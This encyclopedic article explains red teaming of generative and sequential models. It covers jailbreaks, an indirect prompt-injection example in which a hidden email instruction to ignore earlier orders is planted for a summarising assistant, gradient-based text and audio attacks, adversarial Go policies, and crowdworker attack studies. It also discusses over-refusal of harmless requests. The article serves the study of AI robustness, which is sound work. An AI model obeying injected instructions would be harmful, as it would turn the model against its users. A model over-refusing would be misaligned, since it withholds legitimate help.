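# Red teaming of generative and sequential models: how it is done and what it exposes

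## What red teaming a generative model involves

Red teaming is an authorised, structured attack on a system to find its failures so that its owners can fix them. A generative model is a computer model that produces text, images, sound, video or code. Many generative models are also sequential models, which read or produce a series of steps, such as words, sound frames or actions, where each step depends on the ones before it. A red team tries to make such a model do things its developer meant to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or leaking a user's private data.

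### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from US military exercises of the 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colours to a Prussian war game of 1812.

Computer security took up the idea within about a decade, at first under another name. The US Air Force wanted to know whether Multics, a multi-user operating system, could safely hold secret and top-secret files together. From 1972 a "tiger team" tried to break in. On the Multicians website, a history of the system, a developer recalls a meeting at which the team handed over the developer's own password on a slip of paper. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that Multics was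 not certifiably secure. They also cautioned that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but "cannot prove their non-existence". In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams, under that name, to test classified systems.

The Pentagon kept a much wider meaning. Its advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, also counted a devil's advocate who looks for flaws in a war plan as a red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). In AI the meaning has narrowed. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that evade classifiers. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise to date. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 generative products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative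 AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Many people in the field now use "red teaming" to mean only prompting a model until it misbehaves. Majumdar and colleagues think this leaves out the most useful part of the older practice, questioning a plan before anything is built. Some security professionals instead think the term is used too broadly. One practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reported that security colleagues do not accept tests of fairness or ethics as red teaming. Laws have since added their own definitions.

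### How a language model answers, and where its safeguards sit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer is complete. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

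P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model will give that answer 36% of the time and a different one otherwise. A prompt that fails once may therefore work on the next try, so a red team has to repeat its attempts.

In the formula, x contains everything the model reads: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and any web page or email the software has fetched. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to treat them differently, but the model receives them all as a single sequence of tokens.

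After its first round of training, on a vast collection of text, a model will continue a harmful passage about as readily as a harmless one. In safety training, developers show the model examples of good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. They often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the original model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make preferred answers more probable. A refusal then becomes the likely response to a harmful request, while the harmful answer becomes much less probable but remains possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that, for any output with a probability above zero, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out.

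Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming research, give the example of a model that declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. Over-refusal matters to red teams because the easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it decline nearly everything.

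Safety classifiers are models separate from the target, and are often smaller and cheaper to run. One may check the user's request before it reaches the target, and another may check the answer before the user sees it or while the target is still generating it. Either can block the exchange. If a product has both, an attacker needs a request that passes the first classifier, gets the target to comply, and produces an answer that passes the second.

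Testing the whole product shows whether an attack gets past all the safeguards, but it may not show which safeguard stopped a failed attack. Under one developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the red team also tests each safeguard separately to find its weaknesses and improve how it handles unusual cases. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests also running the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards, for comparison.

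### Errors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in what goes wrong and in who is attacking whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model makes a mistake. Suppose a program sorts film reviews into favourable and hostile, and someone changes one letter in a glowing review so that the program files it as hostile. The program has misclassified the review, but it hasn't broken any rule of conduct.

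In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an output that the model's safeguards should prevent. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out pancake recipes. A user asks for one and is refused, then asks for a scene in which a cook talks an apprentice through making breakfast, and the model includes the recipe with quantities. The recipe may be accurate, so this is not the kind of error a classifier makes when it mislabels a film review. Lin and colleagues call the difference subtle, and in practice the techniques overlap. For example, a method for finding small alterations that fool a classifier can also find strings of characters that jailbreak a chatbot.

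Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to override its task. Either the user or someone else can do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier orders and display a malicious link. The user, who only asked for a summary, is the victim. This kind of injection is indirect because the instruction sits in data that the model reads.

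The distinction matters for defence because safety training teaches a model to decline requests that are harmful in themselves, and an injected instruction may not be. For example, "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request from an assistant's owner, but it is an attack when a stranger wrote it.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The attacker can use these gradients to improve an attack step by step. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some forms of access fall in between, such as a service that also reports token probabilities.

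White-box access greatly helps a thorough search, but most commercial systems do not offer it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple hand-written methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Black-box attackers can also build an attack on a model whose weights are public, then try it on the closed target in the hope that it transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built against.

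A red team can choose its level of access, and the Defense Science Board treated this as something to vary deliberately. The Board's longest-running example, a US Navy programme that looked for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines, had access to their details. An AI developer's own testers can likewise use knowledge that outsiders lack. They will probably find more problems in the same time, although outsiders may be unable to exploit some of them.

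### One exercise from start to finish

Singh and colleagues summarise the usual exercise in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the model, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. For example, a supermarket might have a recipe assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' reviews of the recipes, and its standing instructions contain a staff discount code.

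The team starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Microsoft's version also covers the system, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the final impact, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working backwards. Here the supermarket fears giving discounts to strangers and making a customer ill. A bargain hunter with a free account and black-box access could cause the first. The second could happen without an attacker, if a parent asks whether a curry is safe for a child with a nut allergy and gets a wrong answer. Microsoft's team also plays such innocent users, and considers harm to them probably worse than the same output given to someone who worked to get it.

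The next step is to list the forbidden behaviours. The assistant must not reveal the code, call a dish with nuts safe for someone allergic to them, or obey orders hidden in a review. Each entry has to settle awkward cases in advance. For example, spelling the code backwards should count as revealing it.

Then the testers attack, by hand or with an attacker model that writes prompts for them. They record every prompt and reply, and change their approach as they learn how the assistant responds. They should also test the software around the model. In one Microsoft operation, the testers got in through an outdated video-processing component, a conventional software flaw. In another operation, the testers used injected prompts to discover the product's internal functions, hid instructions that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.

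A judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, decides which attempts succeeded. A rule that searches for the discount code is quick but misses the code when it is written backwards. Lin and colleagues note that some studies look for stock refusals such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to judge. In Microsoft's experience, model judges handle simple tasks such as spotting hate speech well but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, so someone who knows about allergies should judge the allergy replies.

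The team can now compute an attack success rate (ASR). In the basic form that Lin and colleagues give, with n attack prompts Q₁ to Qₙ,

ASR = [I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ)] / n

where I is 1 if the judge finds that the target complied and 0 if not. Suppose the testers sent 40 prompts, once each, and 6 worked. The ASR is 6/40, or 15%. The same sum applies outside computing. At the launch of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a 2015 book, its author Micah Zenko described US government testers who carried fake guns and explosives through airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts, a success rate of 96%. Researchers dispute what an ASR measures and when anyone may compare two of them, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets out.

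Besides the 15% figure, the report to the supermarket should give the exact steps that reproduce each failure, how often they work and how bad the result is. At Microsoft, the red team's work ends with the report, and the product's own engineers make the repairs. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the findings, rank them by risk, make repairs and check that the repairs cause no new problems. They regard an exercise without this follow-up as done for show, though they accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds.

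Zenko described a case where the loop was missing. In the 1990s, a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration got through airport security nearly everywhere it tried and reported this to its superiors. Little happened beyond small fines for the airlines, which were then cut to almost nothing in arbitration. The team's leader became a whistleblower after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

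Suppose the supermarket does act, and adds a classifier that blocks any message containing the word "code". On a retest, only 1 of the 40 prompts works, an ASR of 2.5%. But the team also sends 50 ordinary questions, and the assistant now refuses 4 of them, including one about bar codes, so the fix needs another round. The retest also needs new attacks, because blocking the original prompts doesn't show that the assistant can withstand others. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated cycles of this kind.

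### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so their results can be compared, and the test takes little effort to rerun. However, it covers only the harms that its makers had already thought of. Red teams adapt to the system they are testing and can find new kinds of harm, but this requires much more human effort. A failure that a red team finds can later become a benchmark question. Automated attacks have also made the two harder to tell apart, since a program that sends the same stored prompts to every model is close to being a benchmark.

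The results also support different conclusions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, observes that a fixed suite can estimate performance on that suite, while open-ended red teaming can't estimate how common failures are without a sampling model, which describes how the testers drew their attempts and from what pool. The supermarket's testers chose the prompts they thought most likely to work, so their 15% is not the share of customers who will get the code. It does show that the code can leak, which a single success would have been enough to establish.

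Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding a flaw. CSET makes this point about AI, as Karger and Schell did about Multics. Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a large pool would succeed, and that testers draw 40 at random. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The testers would need to draw about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Skilled attackers do better than random draws, but the value of a clean result then depends on their skill, time and access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what the team finds.

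More attempts do not help if they all test the same harms and settings. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) grants that automated attackers beat human ones on the standard benchmarks, finding more vulnerabilities, faster and for less money. But those benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few countries, so the comparison covers only the harms and settings that these teams specified. Testers have to check how much this matters for a given model. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the refusals that developers had trained only in English carried over surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether the same holds for languages with much less text to train on.

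## Altered inputs that mislead sequence models (from 2013)

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choice. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that would

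minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where ‖r‖ is the size of the change. An exact answer is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich, though a person could hardly see the alteration.

Random noise did far less damage than small, well-chosen alterations. One classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable to people, but the chosen alterations reduced its accuracy to zero. Alterations built against one digit-reading network also gave a second, smaller network an error rate of 20%, while larger random noise caused it no errors.

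Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to an input can mislead networks mainly because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each pixel by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where it is negative. The total moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, although no pixel has changed visibly. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1. This explanation led to a fast attack that computes the gradient once and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error.

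The same trick does not carry over directly to text, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers and take a small step along it, but the step will almost never end on the embedding of a real token, so the attacker cannot enter the result as text. Readers also notice changes to text, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

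### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank real replacements instead of following it to a point between them. Let J be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token a, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. For a small move away from e_a, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of the move with g. Replacing token a with token b is a move of e_b − e_a, so

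change in J ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The attacker computes this for every position and every possible replacement, and picks the largest value.

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the rule in a slightly different form. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes the vector by −1 in a's place and +1 in b's, so the estimated change in J is ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. The model gets an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its table of embeddings, so ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b · g and the two forms are equivalent.

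In an example with invented numbers, the film review classifier from the previous section processes "a lovely film" letter by letter. It gives the correct label, favourable, a probability of 82%, so the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.2. The embedding of the letter "v" is (1.0, 0.5), though real embeddings are much longer, and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is (−0.8, 0.6). A gradient step of 0.5 would land on (0.6, 0.8), which is not the embedding of any letter. The attacker therefore scores three real letters, with embeddings of (0.9, 0.7) for "b", (1.2, 0.4) for "c" and (0.5, 1.0) for "w".

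| Replacement | e_b − e_a | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| b ("lobely") | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 |
| c ("locely") | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.16 − 0.06 = −0.22 |
| w ("lowely") | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |

The best choice is "w". It should raise the loss to about 0.9, which corresponds to a 41% probability of "favourable", so the classifier would label the review hostile. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly between two letters, which may be far apart. To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising versions of the text.

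HotFlip ranks every possible single-character replacement after one forward and one backward pass through the model. Testing each replacement separately would take 13,800 runs for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news items into four subjects, allowing it to change up to 10% of the characters. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. With the confidence threshold lowered to 50%, it needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average. People sorted the altered items almost as well as the originals, with median accuracy falling from 87.49% to 85.71%. HotFlip was much less successful at swapping whole words when the replacement had to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, fooling a film review classifier on only 2%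 of the reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

Adding altered texts to the training data lowered the attack's success rate on the news classifier from 98.16% to 69.32%, which was still high. Training on random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%.

### Distracting sentences and universal triggers

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a phrase. The attack added a sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the rest unchanged. To write that sentence, a program changed the names, numbers and other key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. It turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television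 distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack then tried up to five of the remaining sentences on the target model and kept the most damaging one.

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A stronger version of the attack, which used the target's answer probabilities to search for any ten words, grammatical or not, cut the average for four systems to 6.7. Adding one approved sentence picked at random, without querying the target, lowered the best of those four from 80.0 to 46.9 but reduced human scores by only 3.4 points.

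The reading systems failed to react to changes that mattered, such as the difference between ABC and NBC. Jia and Liang call this overstability. It is the opposite of the image classifiers' fault, which was reacting to changes that did not matter.

Both attacks above have to be fitted to each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that would work before any text. They put a placeholder such as "the the the" before a batch of examples and averaged the gradients over the batch. They then used the HotFlip dot product to find the tokens that would most reduce the loss for a chosen wrong answer, and repeated the process. An attacker needs white-box access to build such a trigger, but anyone can then add it to an input.

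Adding three words to favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A second model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When one sentence did follow from the other, adding a single common negative word made the model label 99.43% of the pairs as contradictions. In the training data, that word was more strongly associated with the label "contradiction" than any other word, so the attack exposed a shortcut the model had learned.

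The team also attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. They searched for six tokens that would make thirty racist statements more probable. With this nonsensical prefix, 63 of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement. The prefix included the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone produced such statements in only 2% of samples. On a model three times as large, which they had not used in the search, the same prefix produced such statements in 58% of samples. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the attack did not have to overcome refusals. Later researchers adapted this kind of search to find suffixes that jailbreak chat models.

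### Hidden sentences in speech

Sound is easier to alter than text, because a recording is a long list of numbers that can be changed slightly and still form a recording. The output is hard to control, because a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence, and earlier attackers could only steer it to phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase they chose.

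DeepSpeech cuts audio into 50 frames a second and gives a probability for every character in each frame. It then merges repeated characters and deletes a special blank symbol, so many different sequences of frames can yield the same phrase. For example, "aab", two blanks and "b" become "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the sequences that yield it, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Carlini and Wagner searched for a change δ to the recording that would

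minimise |δ|² + c × loss(x + δ, target phrase)

while keeping δ below a loudness limit. The constant c sets how much the phrase matters compared with the size of the change. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the limit and searched again.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and altered each one to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as ten different wrong phrases. Every attempt produced the exact target phrase. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about 3% as high as the recording's. Somewhat louder changes made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, while making it transcribe nothing from real speech took a smaller change than average. The fast one-step attack that works on images could not produce a chosen phrase, so Goodfellow and colleagues' account of networks as nearly linear did not hold for DeepSpeech.

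The attack needed white-box access and about an hour of computing per recording, and it failed when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, noted that people could also easily hear the earlier alterations. They hid theirs under louder sounds, kept the 100% success rate, and confirmed with listeners that the changes were effectively inaudible. Separately, they made alterations that still worked under simulated room acoustics.

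### Opponents that exploit a player's blind spots

Some sequential models choose actions, and each action affects what they observe next. An attacker usually can't edit those observations directly. A pedestrian, for instance, can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked whether an opponent could defeat such a model just by acting in front of it. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations.)

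The experiments used simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The runner had learned through self-play, that is, by playing against versions of itself. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning and using less than 3% as many steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

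To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against the new blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. So the new blocker's wins had depended on the runner observing its position. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to win. Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers trained another blocker against the retrained runner, that blocker won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

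These robots were not especially skilled, so a much better player might not have this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Players measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

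The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on the scoring rules. The attackers then blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

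Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without help from a computer.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but with further training its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested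 that the original type evaluates groups of stones by local patterns and so fails on large rings.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Target's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, to December 2023 | Leads KataGo to give away two stones, then a rule against repeated positions blocks its recapture | 91% | 512 |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
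| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, notes that the new attacks took more computing than those on an undefended KataGo. But most of the new attacks were variations on a trick that a person can learn to avoid in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. A red team that repeated only the original attack would therefore have passed the two defences that trained KataGo against attacks. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer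 at 512 visits.

If W(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, its average strength is the mean of W(o) over the opponents it usually meets, while its worst-case robustness is the lowest W(o) over all possible opponents. Suppose ring positions come up once in 100,000 ordinary games. Misjudging every one of them hardly lowers a program's average strength, so training does little to correct the mistake, but an adversary can bring about such a position in every game.

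An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because each side learns to exploit any weakness in the other. Actual self-play may stop short of this, since a copy of KataGo has the same blind spot and is unlikely to build the positions that would expose it. Getting better against one opponent also doesn't guarantee getting better against others. As in rock-paper-scissors, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

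Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, though they have not shown this directly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or finding attacks with less computing, since the attack side used 18 times as much as the defence over their nine rounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually fragile. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports weaknesses in self-play programs across seven small games, including simple forms of poker, but in those tests the attacker could take away a player's legal moves, which an ordinary opponent can't do.

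### Typos and formatting in current language models

Large language models still lose accuracy when the text has small errors that a person would ignore. One reason may be that a typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and changes of spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, lost about as much as models with public weights. Rewording the text with another language model did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy.

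*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the effects of typos and harmless filler words. Filler had almost no effect, but swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems by 13 points, while its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions held steady. Keyboard errors lowered scores on a set of Chinese mathematics problems by 30 points. The same pattern appeared in frontier models, and GPT-5.4's thinking mode, which reasons at length before it answers, did not prevent it.

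Tests in English can miss some of these errors. A Korean syllable is a block of several letters, so one wrong keystroke can turn it into a different valid syllable or break it apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of four models fell steadily as such errors increased, and that larger models were also affected.

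These effects are large enough to distort comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues, cited in *perturber* (2026), found that a single kind of alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Studies also program their typos differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *perturber* offers a standard set of 68 alterations to fix this.

Messy text can cause a model to make more mistakes without making it easier to jailbreak. Ebrahimi and colleagues recount that in 2017, putting spaces or dots between letters could drastically change the score from Google's tool for detecting toxic comments. Disguises like these now seem to achieve little on their own against the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made 50,000 attempts with a tool that obfuscates harmful requests in fixed ways, and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of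 them. Attacks that adapted to the models' replies did far better.

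## People as attackers (from 2019)

Most of the attacks in the previous section needed a program to search for them, but people can also attack a language model just by writing to it. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (2019) turned this into a routine for improving a model. They hired crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe.

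The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had black-box access. They typed a message, saw how the classifier labeled it, and had two tries to earn each of five points. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it on them and began another round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. In the fourth round, workers had to write an offensive reply in an ongoing conversation.

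| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages with profanity | Messages with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 (replies in a conversation) | 2.89 | 1.6% | 4.9% |

Workers who wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat used profanity 18.2% of the time. Those who had to beat one relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The fourth round was easier for workers because the classifier classified each reply without the earlier conversation. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult only if the other person has just said they love to read.

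The final classifier had an F1 score of 67.6 on held-out messages from the first three rounds, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct. But retraining also caused more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, 29% of the final classifier's alarms were wrong, compared with 15% for the original.

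### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers attack chat models instead of a classifier. The 324 workers, all in the United States, chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things on topics of their choice. They did not know which model they were chatting with. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

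At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. The researchers used the choices workers made while attacking one of the models to train a preference model that scores any reply for harmlessness.

The study compared four versions of the assistant, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights). The plain version had one sample conversation in its prompt. The prompted version had 14, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third version used rejection sampling. It wrote 16 replies, a preference model scored them for harmlessness, and the worker saw the best two. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the same preference model.

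The model with rejection sampling was the hardest to attack by the workers' own ratings, though often because it gave evasive answers. The prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain one. This surprised the researchers, who had earlier found that such prompting made models less toxic on a fixed set of test prompts.

The study's best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions did not. The harmlessness scores show this clearly, and at 52 billion parameters RLHF matched rejection sampling. But the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any version. RLHF trains a model to raise its harmlessness score, so a good score is partly to be expected. The result is therefore good evidence that the training worked as intended, but weaker evidence that people found the larger models harder to break.

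The workers' ratings have their own problem, which is that people disagree about what counts as success. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, half with the prompted model and half with the RLHF model. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, κ was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55 at best. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.49 means that they agree about 75% of the time. Workers rated roughly 35% of their attacks as successful, and other judges could have arrived at a noticeably different figure.

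In a tagged sample, the most common attacks sought discriminatory remarks, hate speech or encouragement of violence. Among the common types, requests for help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler. Some workers asked for personal details, and the models sometimes made them up, including an address that did not exist.

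The experiment also included two repairs, rejection sampling and RLHF, which both used the preference model trained on the attacks. Both reduced the average harm, but many harmful replies remained. Anthropic published the attacks for others to use. Paying the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000.

### Experts on GPT-4

Some workers had asked Anthropic's models how to make bombs or drugs, and the researchers could not be sure those workers could judge the answers. To test GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, according to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 and ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, 2023. The experts tested early versions of the model and later ones with some safeguards in place. OpenAI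 had found that the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was too awkward for them to test effectively.

In one test, experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions about unconventional weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The experts did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 this way.

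OpenAI then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and added classifiers to its monitoring. The system card shows answers from before and after these changes. The launch version refused to explain how to launder money undetected, which the early version had done. But it still wrote a hostile sentence about followers of Judaism when a user asked for an antisemitic statement worded so that Twitter would not remove it. OpenAI picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the changes worked.

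### The public contest at DEF CON

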